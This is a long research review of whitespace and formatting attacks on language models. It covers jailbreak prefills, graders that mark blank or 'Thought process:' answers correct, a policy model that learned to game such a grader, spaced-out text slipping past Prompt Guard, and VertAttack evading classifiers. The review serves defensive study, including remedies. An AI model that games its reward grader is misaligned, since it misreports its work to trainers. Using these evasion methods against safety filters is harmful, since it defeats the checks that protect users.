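No published study appears to have repeated the lone-space test on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), who tested 32 open models, most of them from 2025, in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. For each request, they wrote a short passage that imitates a model starting to reason its way towards compliance. Placing the passage at the start of the model's answer raised the rate of harmful answers by 35 to 41 percentage points, and from 0.6% to 96.5% for one model, Seed-OSS-36B. Placing it at the end of the user's message raised the rate by only 3 to 5 points. The start of the answer is therefore still a weak point, as it was for Vicuna, though these passages are a far stronger influence than a space.

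Newer models may well be less sensitive to the space. In the same study, a Mistral model from December 2025 had an attack success rate about 40 points lower than one from the 7B series. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) altered the user's text with zero-width and other special Unicode characters. The attacks succeeded in 4% of attempts on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 84% on a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. He used only ten base requests, scored responses partly by keywords, and did not change the template.

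Attackers have moved on from single characters. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) presents a program that automatically varies the system message, role labels and separators in a template, searching for versions that weaken refusals without making the model less accurate. Repeating the original experiment on current open models would be much simpler, since Lin and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per character on a single graphics processor.

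## Blank answers and split words against models that judge or filter text

Lin and colleagues put a space where a chat model's answer should begin. A space can also be the entire answer given to a language model that grades answers, and some graders mark it correct more than half the time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues began studying this problem after a training run that relied on such a grader went wrong, and they reported their findings in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

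### Marking an empty answer

The grader receives a question, a reference answer and the answer it has to mark. It outputs YES if the two answers match and NO otherwise. Developers use a language model for this because a fixed rule often fails to recognise a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form. On one public test of graders, a rule-based checker for mathematics was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o was right 94% of the time.

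Zhao and colleagues submitted ten worthless answers to every question. One was a single space, three were punctuation marks (a full stop, a comma and a colon), and six were phrases that might open a solution, such as "Thought process:" and "Solution". A false positive is a worthless answer that the grader marks correct. The prompt for general-purpose models included an instruction to output NO if an answer was unclear or incomplete, which covered blank answers.

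The questions came from five sets. Multi-subject and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K has school arithmetic, MATH has harder school problems, and AIME has olympiad-level ones. Each cell below gives two false positive rates as percentages, first for the blank answer and then the average for the other nine strings.

| Grader | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
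|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 76.8 / 65.1 | 82.9 / 75.9 | 88.5 / 82.8 | 92.4 / 87.2 | 95.1 / 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7 / 51.6 | 57.2 / 62.9 | 89.0 / 87.5 | 70.0 / 79.7 | 17.9 / 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 15.0 | 14.4 / 12.6 | 23.8 / 21.9 | 3.1 / 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 / 10.5 | 25.5 / 19.6 | 35.9 / 19.9 | 29.0 / 16.2 | 3.9 / 3.6 |
| o1 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 5.3 | 17.2 / 17.7 | 8.5 / 6.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
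| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0 / 0.8 | 3.9 / 2.5 | 14.8 / 3.5 | 57.7 / 22.0 | 56.2 / 25.1 |
| General-Verifier | 26.7 / 2.2 | 28.6 / 3.6 | 53.4 / 4.5 | 66.8 / 7.9 | 50.5 / 10.8 |
| Omni-Judge | 49.9 / 16.3 | 37.6 / 13.7 | 24.9 / 6.7 | 49.4 / 20.5 | 13.9 / 2.6 |

Other researchers had trained the last two models specifically for grading, and both accepted the blank answer much more often than most of the other strings. Apart from the blank answer, General-Verifier's main weakness was "Thought process:", which it accepted for 87% of the AIME questions. GPT-4o accepted the blank answer for 36% of the GSM8K questions but a lone comma for only 0.3%, so a grader can be more likely to accept a missing answer than a visible wrong one. These graders date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may behave differently.

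### Why a grader accepts nothing

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question and compared the reference answer with its own solution. A grader that does this will output YES whenever it solves the problem correctly, regardless of what the student wrote. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are more prone to this. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on grading models, treats the same tendency as the root cause.

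If the hypothesis is right, graders should accept fewer blank answers on problems they cannot solve. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o fit this pattern, since their acceptance rates fall from GSM8K to MATH to AIME. Llama-3-70B does not, because it accepted 95% of blank answers on AIME and is very unlikely to have solved that many olympiad problems.

Removing the question from the prompt is a more direct test, because the grader then has nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's rate for the blank answer fell from 89.0% to zero on GSM8K and from 70.0% to 0.9% on MATH, but only from 57.2% to 51.3% on NaturalReasoning. Solving the question seems to explain much of the problem in mathematics but little of it in general reasoning, at least for this model. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when grading mathematics, but are more cautious about other subjects, where a grader may need it to decide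 whether two differently worded answers agree.

Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts gave mixed results. With Qwen2.5-72B, the rate for the blank answer dropped from 49.7% to 5.0% on Multi-subject but rose from 70.0% to 84.8% on MATH. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 14.4% to 91.3% on GSM8K. Perhaps the extra reasoning made these models more likely to solve the problem themselves.

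Model size alone is a poor predictor of the false positive rate. Among the Qwen2.5 models, average rates were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Despite its low rate, the smallest model was a poor judge, because its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with people's.

### When the verdict is a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions and is adjusted to make high-reward answers more likely. If a grader supplies the reward, YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. Suppose the model in training can solve half the GSM8K problems and the grader marks every real attempt correctly. Real attempts would then earn 0.5 on average, but blank answers would earn 0.89 with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, so training would favour blank answers.

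The training run that prompted the study failed in this way, though with a phrase instead of a space. Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, when the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The trained model then answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:", and the grader marked about 90% of all its answers correct.

The replies that Zhao and colleagues list from this model include no blank answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces occasionally, and models open solutions with "Thought process:" far more often than they submit nothing. The high rates for blank answers still matter because they show how little an answer may need to contain to earn a reward from a grader.

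### Training on openings without answers

A developer can block blank answers with one line of code that rejects whitespace-only submissions. That check would not stop the one-word answer "Solution", and a list of banned phrases would soon be out of date. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their three English phrases and found several more that worked on GPT-4o. The model accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half the GSM8K questions.

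They therefore changed the grader's training data, starting from 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train an earlier grader, Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it NO. A typical example contains only a statement that the solution must find the mode, median and average of some donations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter version.

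| Grader | Blank answer, NaturalReasoning | Blank answer, MATH | All ten strings, average | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 17.1% | 23.8% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 11.5% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Multi-sub RM is the fairest comparison for Master-RM-7B because both use the same base model, prompt and original examples. Multi-sub RM already showed most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen2.5-7B was given a different prompt, which may have contributed. The 20,000 examples added for Master-RM-7B removed most of the remaining errors, nearly all of which were on NaturalReasoning. None of the ten test strings was in the added data, so the grader had learned something more general than a list of phrases. Zhao and colleagues describe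 their graders as consistently immune, which is slightly too strong for the larger one, because it still accepted the Spanish word for "solution" on 5.4% of the NaturalReasoning questions.

A grader trained on so many extra NO labels might start rejecting correct answers. To check this, five of the researchers marked 500 real answers by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa with the human verdicts was 0.90 for Master-RM-7B and 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On two public tests of graders, Master-RM-7B was 0.6 points less accurate than Multi-sub RM on the easier one and 1.9 points more accurate on the harder one. The extra labels therefore did little or no harm to the grading of ordinary answers.

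### Prompt Guard and inserted spaces

Models that judge text for harm have a related weakness. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that inserting characters into words can make the tokeniser split them in ways that make harmful content harder for a judging model to recognise. Gröndahl and colleagues used word splitting against much simpler classifiers in 2018.

Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that developers can use to screen text before it reaches a language model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes two kinds of attack that Prompt Guard should detect. A prompt injection hides instructions in third-party material, such as a web page, and a jailbreak tries to override the language model's safety training. According to news reports listed in the OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), attacks written with spaces between the letters got past the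 first version of Prompt Guard.

Meta released Llama Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and advises developers to switch to it. The documentation for the larger version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, says its modified tokeniser should resist "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), Meta's paper on a wider set of security tools, calls this a hardened tokenisation mechanism. Neither description explains how it works.

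However, the tokeniser's configuration file is public, and Chester (2025) examined it in *Tokenization Confusion*. Before splitting the text into tokens, the tokeniser reduces repeated spaces to one and deletes the spaces that remain. It then applies NFKC normalisation and deletes spaces again to remove any ordinary spaces that NFKC created.

The tokeniser now has to find words in an unbroken string. It uses a method called Unigram, in which every token in the vocabulary has a probability *p*. Of all the ways to divide the string *x* into tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, it chooses the one with the highest total score:

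$$\underset{t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n = x}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i)$$

Deleting the spaces turns both "The boat rose" and "T h e b o a t r o s e" into "Theboatrose", so the classifier receives identical tokens and must give both the same label. This had worked only for the character-based classifiers of 2018. With the Unigram tokeniser, it can also work for a model that reads larger units, because the tokeniser can recover most words without the spaces.

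Removing every space also removes the word boundaries, so the tokeniser can split the text in the wrong places. "An ice cream" and "a nice cream" both become "anicecream" in lowercase, and at least one of them will reach the classifier with the wrong boundaries. A wrong split can also hide a word that the classifier relies on. The software library DragonHPC includes its own code for running Prompt Guard, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard*, which prepares text by removing only the spaces that break up larger tokens. This should preserve more of the real boundaries.

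### Evidence for the new tokeniser

Meta's published results show a large improvement over the first version, but not how much of it came from the tokeniser. On a private set of English prompts, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks, the new 86-million-parameter version caught 97.5%, and the smaller new version caught 88.7%. Meta attributes the increase to a new loss function, the formula that scores the classifier's errors during training, which now penalises overconfident verdicts on harmless prompts. Meta also narrowed the task to explicit attempts to override instructions, because the first version's broader definition had produced too many false positives.

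A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks while reading text that contains injected instructions. At a threshold that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the first version prevented 67.6% of attacks, and the two new versions prevented 81.2% and 78.4%. This comparison also reflects the combined effect of all the changes.

Chester confirmed that the new tokeniser deletes ordinary spaces, which is good evidence that it stops the simplest form of the attack. He also found that the new classifier still labelled some malicious prompts as safe, including some that a language model behind it could understand. He reports only individual examples from the 86-million-parameter version, so his results do not show how often the classifier fails. Meta warns that attackers may design prompts to avoid detection.

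### Changing the examples or changing the input

The new tokeniser guarantees that if two texts differ only in their ordinary spaces, the classifier receives the same input and cannot treat them differently. No test set is needed to show this, but the guarantee does not cover any other alteration. Training cannot give such a guarantee, and the retrained grader still accepted a few worthless answers. It did, however, learn to reject blank answers and punctuation marks from examples that contained only full sentences.

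Neither remedy would work well for the other problem. Deleting the space from a blank answer leaves an empty answer, which the grader still has to reject. Adding split words to Prompt Guard's training data might help, as it did for Gröndahl and colleagues' word-based classifiers, but probably only partly.

Both remedies require retraining, because a classifier trained on text with normal word boundaries would probably do badly on text without them. The evidence is stronger for the grader's remedy, since Zhao and colleagues compared the retrained grader with a nearly identical model that lacked the extra examples. An equivalent test for Prompt Guard would be to train two copies that differ only in their tokenisers, then compare them on harmless prompts and on attacks with and without inserted spaces.

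## Blank lines and indentation in prompts and source code

Prompt Guard 2 can delete every space because it only has to label a text. A model that answers questions or writes programs needs some of the layout, so changing it can affect the output. Most experiments measure a model's sensitivity to formatting by altering line breaks, spacing or indentation and counting the extra errors. To demonstrate an attack, a researcher must also show that someone with a particular goal could control the whitespace and would reach that goal more often by changing it.

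### The same question in different layouts

Developers often write prompts with labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and include one or more solved examples. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the layout of such prompts while keeping the question and examples the same. Their program could change the separator after a label, the characters between fields, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of the options. It could also put no space, one space, two spaces or a tab between the word "option" and its number. The researchers took these variants from prompts people had written and excluded unnatural combinations.

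*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* measured how much accuracy varied with prompt layout on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median difference between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points across the Llama-2 and Falcon models. The largest difference, on Llama-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

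Ten layouts can easily miss the extremes, so the researchers also searched 320 layouts on two models that were more expensive to run. Llama-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The real difference between the two models is probably larger, because the researchers scored GPT-3.5 with a method that generally produced larger spreads.

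Many of these layouts differed in punctuation or capitals as well as whitespace. The paper also gives examples in which a single element changed, and in several of them the only change was a space. It scores answers both by "ranking", which takes the valid option the model rates most probable, and by "matching", which checks whether the model's output begins with the right answer.

| Task | Change | Scoring | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
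|---|---|---|---|---|
| 317, fields on one line | Add a space after each "::" | Ranking | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| 317, fields on separate lines | Remove the space after each "::" | Matching | 24.5% | 54.6% |
| 904, fields on separate lines | Remove the space after each "::" | Ranking | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| 280 | Replace the colon after each label with a space | Ranking | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| 280 | Replace the colon after each label with a space | Matching | 61.2% | 33.2% |

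Adding a space helped in the first row, and removing one helped in the next two. The last two rows compare the same pair of layouts, and which layout does better seems to depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Task 280 asks the model to sort passages about stereotypes into four types, so guessing would normally score far higher than 4.3%. The model may have kept choosing a label that was rarely correct.

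These are extreme cases. Across all 53 tasks, 11% of single changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points under ranking, and 24% did so under matching. Part of the difference arises because matching lets the model give an answer that isn't one of the valid options, while ranking doesn't. A layout can therefore lower a model's score by making it answer in the wrong form, even if it could have chosen the right option.

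The effect of a gap evidently depends on the rest of the layout, so developers cannot solve the problem by finding the best kind of spacing. In a test of 500 layouts per task on Llama-2-7B, accuracy varied widely between individual layouts, but none of the four gaps between "option" and its number gave clearly different accuracy from the others on any task.

#### Searching for the best and worst layouts

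Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs. Sclar and colleagues reduced this with Thompson sampling, a method that spends most of its runs on the layouts that look most promising. For each layout *i*, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy and draws a random value from it:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

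Here *N*ᵢ is the number of questions tried with the layout and *S*ᵢ is the number answered correctly. The constants *α*ᵢ and *β*ᵢ express a starting guess based on the accuracy of the task's original layout. The program picks the layout with the highest draw, tries it on another batch of questions, and updates the counts. A layout with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again. After using half its budget to find the best layout, the program looks for the worst by picking the lowest draws.

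The method estimated the spread to within 1 point using 51,200 runs. Dividing the same number of runs equally among the layouts gave an error of 4 points.

The search uses only a model's answers, so an attacker with black-box access could run it too, but they would also need control of the layout, which the developer normally chooses. An attack built on one model would also transfer badly to another. When one layout did worse than another on Llama-2-7B, it also did worse on Llama-2-13B in only 57% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sclar and colleagues used the search to measure the range of accuracy that an ordinary user might encounter, not to attack models.

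They were mainly concerned about comparisons between models. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points under another layout. They recommend reporting a range of results over several layouts instead of a single score. Their figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so a current model would need its own measurement.

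### Paragraph breaks and absent objects

Vision-language models can describe an image in words, but they sometimes mention objects that are not in it. Researchers call this object hallucination. Han, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Skip \n*, connected these errors with paragraph breaks in the model's own description. (Programmers write a line break as "\n".)

Han and colleagues attribute this to training data in which the text after a paragraph break often deals with something different from the text before it. A model that has learned this pattern tends to change the subject after a break, which they call "semantic shift bias". If the model has already described what is clearly visible, the new subject is more likely to be something that isn't there.

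They asked six open models to describe 5,000 photographs in detail, and compared the text before and after a line break. For five of the models, between 17% and 24% of the passages before a break named an absent object, compared with 52% to 58.8% of those after it. For the sixth, InstructBLIP, the shares were 48% and 56%. (The paper's formula assigns the label for this measure to the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and gives the label for that share to this one. The two definitions seem to have changed places, because the share of descriptions with at least one error should be the larger number, as it is throughout the results.)

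This comparison cannot separate the effect of the break from the effect of position. Text after a break always comes later than the text before it, and a model that has already named the obvious objects may start inventing others even without a break.

#### Inserting a break

Adding the break artificially is a better test. Han and colleagues let each model write until it had produced one, two or three full stops, inserted a paragraph break, and let it continue. Unlike the blank lines that RAID's paragraph attack added to finished texts, this break could influence everything the model wrote next. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that named an absent object when the model always chose the most probable next token.

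| Model | No inserted break | After 1st full stop | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 48.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 48.4 | 58.3 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 60.6 |

The increases are much smaller than most of the gaps between text before and after a break, so position probably explains a good part of those gaps. An extra paragraph break also changes less for a model that already writes them, so InstructBLIP is the most informative case. It seems to have written very few line breaks, since preventing them later made almost no difference, yet an inserted break raised its error rate by about 10 points. Longer descriptions might explain some of this increase, because this test did not control for length.

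Han and colleagues call the insertion an attack, but explain in a footnote that they use it to observe the effect of the line break. They inserted the line break into the model's output as it was being generated, which someone who only uploads a photograph cannot do. An attacker could, for example, use a developer interface that lets the caller supply the start of an answer, but still could not choose which absent object the model named.

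#### Preventing the break

The first remedy makes it impossible for the model to write a line break. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If *L* is the list of scores, the adjusted list is

$$\hat{L} = L - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\backslash n}$$

where **1** is a list with a one in the position of the line-break token and zeros everywhere else. Han and colleagues set *λ* to infinity, so the probability of a line break became zero.

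Blocking line breaks also made many descriptions shorter, and a shorter description has fewer opportunities for error. The researchers therefore cut the original descriptions to the same length for comparison. These are again the percentages of descriptions that named an absent object:

| Model | Original | Original, cut to equal length | Line breaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 48.6 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
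| InstructBLIP-7B | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7 | 45.0 | 38.6 |
| Fuyu-8B | 59.7 | 44.4 | 38.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.6 | 35.0 | 33.0 |

MiniGPT-v2 has the largest drop, almost 30 points, but cutting its original descriptions short achieves nearly all of it. At equal length, BakLLaVA and LLaVA-1.5-7B keep about half their improvement, and the larger LLaVA model improves from 42.1% to 35.3%. Blocking line breaks therefore has a real but moderate effect on four of the six models, and little or none on the other two.

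The second remedy is to add "in one paragraph" to the request. In descriptions of equal length, this lowered the error rate by 2 to 6 percentage points for three models, left InstructBLIP's unchanged, and raised it for LLaVA-1.5-7B (from 36.2% to 39.4%) and slightly for Fuyu. The request may have done so little for Fuyu because that model was not trained to follow instructions. Five different wordings of the request for unbroken text gave InstructBLIP error rates from 30.5% to 48.9%. Since InstructBLIP hardly used line breaks, the wording must have affected its descriptions in some other way, perhaps by making them shorter.

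Han and colleagues did not find the problem in GPT-4, and left open whether larger models would overcome it.

### Tabs and blank lines in code

In Python, indenting a line can change what a function does, but adding a blank line between two statements does not. A model that completes code should respond to changes in indentation and ignore added blank lines.

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested nine versions of three models (CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J) on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with automatic tests. In the formatting experiments, the prompt contained a description of the function and the first half of a correct solution. The model wrote the rest, and its answer counted as correct if the finished function passed the tests.

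The researchers altered the prompt without changing what the code did. For each alteration, they calculated the loss as

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{\text{Pass} - \text{Robust pass}}{\text{Pass}}$$

where "pass" is the share of problems that the model solved from the original prompt and "robust pass" is the share it solved from every altered version of the prompt. A model that solved 50% of the problems before a change and 40% after it would have a loss of 20%. The table gives the median loss of the nine models, calculated from the published results, with the lowest and highest in brackets. A negative loss means that the model did better on the altered prompts.

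| Alteration | Versions tested | Loss on HumanEval | Loss on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange tabs and spaces in the indentation | 1 | 0.0% (−4.2 to 22.6) | −0.5% (−11.6 to 4.7) |
| Split the longest line in two | 1 | 4.4% (−3.3 to 9.7) | 2.5% (0.3 to 14.6) |
| Blank line between description and code | 1 | 2.4% (0.0 to 6.3) | 4.0% (0.2 to 17.8) |
| Blank line at the end of the prompt | 1 | 11.3% (−1.5 to 26.8) | 23.3% (8.1 to 29.2) |
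| Blank lines at random positions | 5 | 24.7% (10.6 to 31.7) | 37.4% (16.7 to 45.4) |

Swapping tabs and spaces changes the start of almost every line of code, but most models did about as well as before, presumably because they had often seen both styles in training. The exception on HumanEval was the smaller InCoder model, whose score fell by 22.6%. It had solved only 19% of the problems before the swap, so the drop represents few problems.

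A net loss near zero can also hide changes in both directions. When tabs were exchanged on MBPP, the largest Python-trained CodeGen model had a net loss of only 0.9%, but its result changed on 6.9% of problems, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

The figures for random blank lines look the worst partly because Wang and colleagues made five versions of each prompt and required a correct answer to all five, whereas the other alterations had one version each. If each version independently caused 5.5% of the correct answers to fail, about a quarter of those answers would fail at least once, since 1 − 0.945⁵ is roughly 0.25. The same problems probably failed repeatedly, so the loss for a single version would be between 5.5% and 24.7% on HumanEval.

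The blank line at the end of the prompt is easier to interpret, because the paper tested only one version of it. It comes just before the model begins to write, like the trailing space that weakened Vicuna's refusals. In one of the paper's examples, a function has to square some numbers in a list, cube others, leave the rest unchanged and add up the results. CodeGen completed it correctly from the original prompt. With a blank line at the end, it wrote the code for cubing but omitted the code for unchanged numbers, so the total was wrong. Programmers often use a blank line to separate one step from the next, which may have led the model to finish too early. That would resemble Han and colleagues' explanation for paragraph breaks, but neither experiment tests the connection.

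Changing the spaces in the English description did more damage than any of these changes to the code. In a separate experiment, without the half-finished solution, Wang and colleagues randomly inserted and deleted single spaces, producing errors such as "w hichare" for "which are". The median loss was 39% on HumanEval and 44% on MBPP, again with five versions per prompt. These edits are more like the word splitting in earlier hate-speech experiments than a change in code formatting.

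#### From accidents to attackers

*ReCode* tested changes that programmers might make in their normal work. Wang and colleagues applied the changes at random and explicitly excluded attacks that use the model's responses to choose the next change. They measured how often correct code became incorrect, but an attacker would usually want something more specific, such as a particular security flaw.

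Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark to Llama 3 and CodeLlama in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*. They found that Llama 3, a general model, was more robust in some tests than CodeLlama, which specialises in code. Changes to individual characters had mixed effects, and changes to whole words were a greater problem. These categories are broader than whitespace, so the results do not show whether the newer models handle blank lines better.

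They also say that the attacker might be someone who has broken into the server that runs the model, or an insider who can alter prompts before the model receives them. Like someone who can edit a chat template, either would have more effective options than whitespace. The main advantage of whitespace is that a programmer who later checked the prompt might overlook it.

### What a formatter may change

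Many programmers use an automatic formatter, a program that rewrites the layout of code in a standard style. Running one before the code reaches a model is a form of normalisation. Unlike Prompt Guard's tokeniser, a formatter must preserve the whitespace that has meaning. Here is an untidy four-line function, with a blank line before the last statement:

```python
def greet(name):
  if name=="":
        name="old  friend"

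  return   "Hello, "+name
```

A formatter could turn it into this:

```python
def greet(name):
    if name == "":
        name = "old  friend"
    return "Hello, " + name
```

Both versions do the same thing. They add "Hello, " to a name, or to "old  friend" if the name is empty.

| Whitespace | May a formatter change it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces before "if" and "return" | Yes, if it changes both lines together | Python compares the depth of lines and does not require a fixed width |
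| Gaps around "==", "=" and "+" | Yes | Python ignores them |
| Extra spaces after "return" | Yes | Python ignores them |
| The blank line | Yes | Python ignores it |
| The space between "def" and "greet" | It may not remove it | "defgreet" would be a single name |
| The depth of "return" compared with "if" | No | It determines when the line runs |
| The two spaces between "old" and "friend" | No | They are part of the text that the function returns |

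If the formatter moved "return" four spaces to the right in the tidy version, the line would belong to the "if" block. The function would then greet only people without a name and return nothing for everyone else. Python would still load it without an error, because the altered function is valid code.

A formatter defends only against the differences it removes, and formatters commonly keep single blank lines inside functions because programmers use them to group related statements. Random blank lines, which did the most damage of *ReCode*'s formatting changes, could therefore remain unless the developer also deletes them from the copy that the model reads.

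Formatters also have trouble with unfinished code, because most have to work out a program's structure before they can rearrange it. A prompt that stops straight after `if name == "":` has no complete structure, and such prompts are common in code completion. Formatters cannot repair a split word in the English description either, because Python stores the description as text, which formatters leave unchanged.

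Normalising the layout makes a model's behaviour consistent, but not necessarily better. If the standard style suits the model badly, every user will get the worse result. The effects of layout varied in Sclar and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason to measure accuracy with the chosen style before adopting it.

#### Spacing as evidence of authorship

DetectCodeGPT, a detector of AI-written code that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, also relies on formatting. It inserts random spaces and line breaks into a program and measures how much less predictable the program becomes to a language model. Models tend to space code more regularly than people do, so the insertions should reduce predictability more in machine-written code. The detector therefore treats a large drop as a sign that a model wrote the program.

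This design suggests that a formatter would not disguise machine-written code well, because the spacing would be at least as regular as before. The greater risk is to human programmers, many of whom format their files automatically. Their code might lose the irregular spacing that helps identify it as human, which could raise the false positive rate.

Someone trying to evade the detector would do better to add irregular gaps where Python ignores them, such as around "==" or between statements. The detector's operator could format every program before checking it, but this would also remove evidence of human authorship, as cleaning the input does for HelloSimpleAI. These predictions follow from the method, not from experiments. Testing them would require human and machine-written programs in three forms (original, formatted and deliberately irregular), with the detector's threshold fixed in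 advance.

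## Words written vertically to fool text classifiers

In *VertAttack*, Rusert (2024) used line breaks and padding to rewrite the words that most influenced a classifier as columns of letters, which people can read downwards but the classifier receives row by row. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier fell from 94% to 13%. Spammers had similarly cut whole messages into vertical strips, but Rusert's program moves only some of the words, which it picks by running the classifier on trial versions of the text.

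### From a line to a column

The program has black-box access to the classifier, including the probability it gives each label. Like TextBugger, the program deletes each word in turn to find the one whose absence most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then writes that word vertically and runs the classifier on the result, repeating the process with another word until the classifier gives a wrong label. Stacking three words of a 20-word review takes about 60 runs of the classifier, because the program tries 20 deletions to find the first word, 19 for the second and 18 for the third.

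To form a column, the program leaves the first letter in the line and puts the others below it, one to a row. It pads each new row with spaces to match the width of the words above, so that the letters stay aligned. It divides a long text into blocks of a fixed number of words, which keeps each column close to its own line. The illustration in *VertAttack* is a restaurant complaint, "I really hate this restaurant, it deserves no love." The program stacks "hate" and then "no":

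```
I really h this restaurant, it
         a
         t
         e
deserves n love.
         o
```

The classifier receives the rows in order, as "I really h this restaurant, it a t e deserves n love. o". Three words separate the "h" in "hate" from its other letters. Two columns in the same block are more confusing because their letters alternate. If the whole complaint were on one line, the "a" and the "o" would share a row, and the classifier would receive "a o t e". A filter that merges single letters, as POPFile did with "M O R T G A G E", would produce "ate" from the first layout and "aote" from the second.

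### Results on five tasks

Rusert attacked up to 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain film reviews, AG News contains news articles in four categories, and CoLA contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. ALBERT and DistilBERT are lighter variants of BERT. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before and after an attack built on that classifier. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives its average accuracy after attacks built on a different classifier.

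| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.2 → 4.7 | 94.2 → 8.0 | 94.7 → 20.2 | Not tested | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 12.5 | 92.7 → 13.4 | 94.0 → 13.4 | Not tested | 52.1 |
| CoLA | 81.2 → 5.5 | 82.9 → 14.8 | 85.7 → 1.2 | 82.5 → 15.5 | 32.5 |
| QNLI | 90.4 → 33.5 | Not tested | 91.7 → 32.4 | 86.0 → 35.6 | 64.4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.4 → 6.7 | 84.8 → 14.7 | 88.6 → 25.8 | Not tested | 47.0 |

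Random guessing would score 50% on every task except AG News. Accuracy can fall below chance, to 13%, because the program keeps stacking words until the classifier gets the label wrong. The transfer figures are a better measure of how much the columns hide, because nobody had checked those texts against the classifier being tested. They are also closer to what an attacker could expect in practice, since websites rarely reveal which classifier they use, let alone its scores. On both sets of film reviews, the classifiers' accuracy after transfer was about the same as random guessing.

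CoLA's low transfer figure probably has a different cause. Three of its twelve transfer results are exactly 31.6%, as one would expect if 31.6% of the original sentences were ungrammatical and the classifiers labeled every altered sentence ungrammatical. That label would be reasonable, because a sentence with loose letters below it is not normal English, so CoLA is a poor test of this attack. The attack was least effective on QNLI, where Rusert altered only the sentence and not the question. Rusert suggests that inputs in two parts may be harder to attack.

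Rusert found that BERT classified texts correctly more often when a larger share of their words was vertical. He attributes this partly to VertAttack adding no new words that could confuse the classifier. But VertAttack stops as soon as it fools the classifier, so the texts with the most vertical words are mainly those on which it had kept failing. The pattern therefore does not mean that writing more words vertically makes a text easier to classify.

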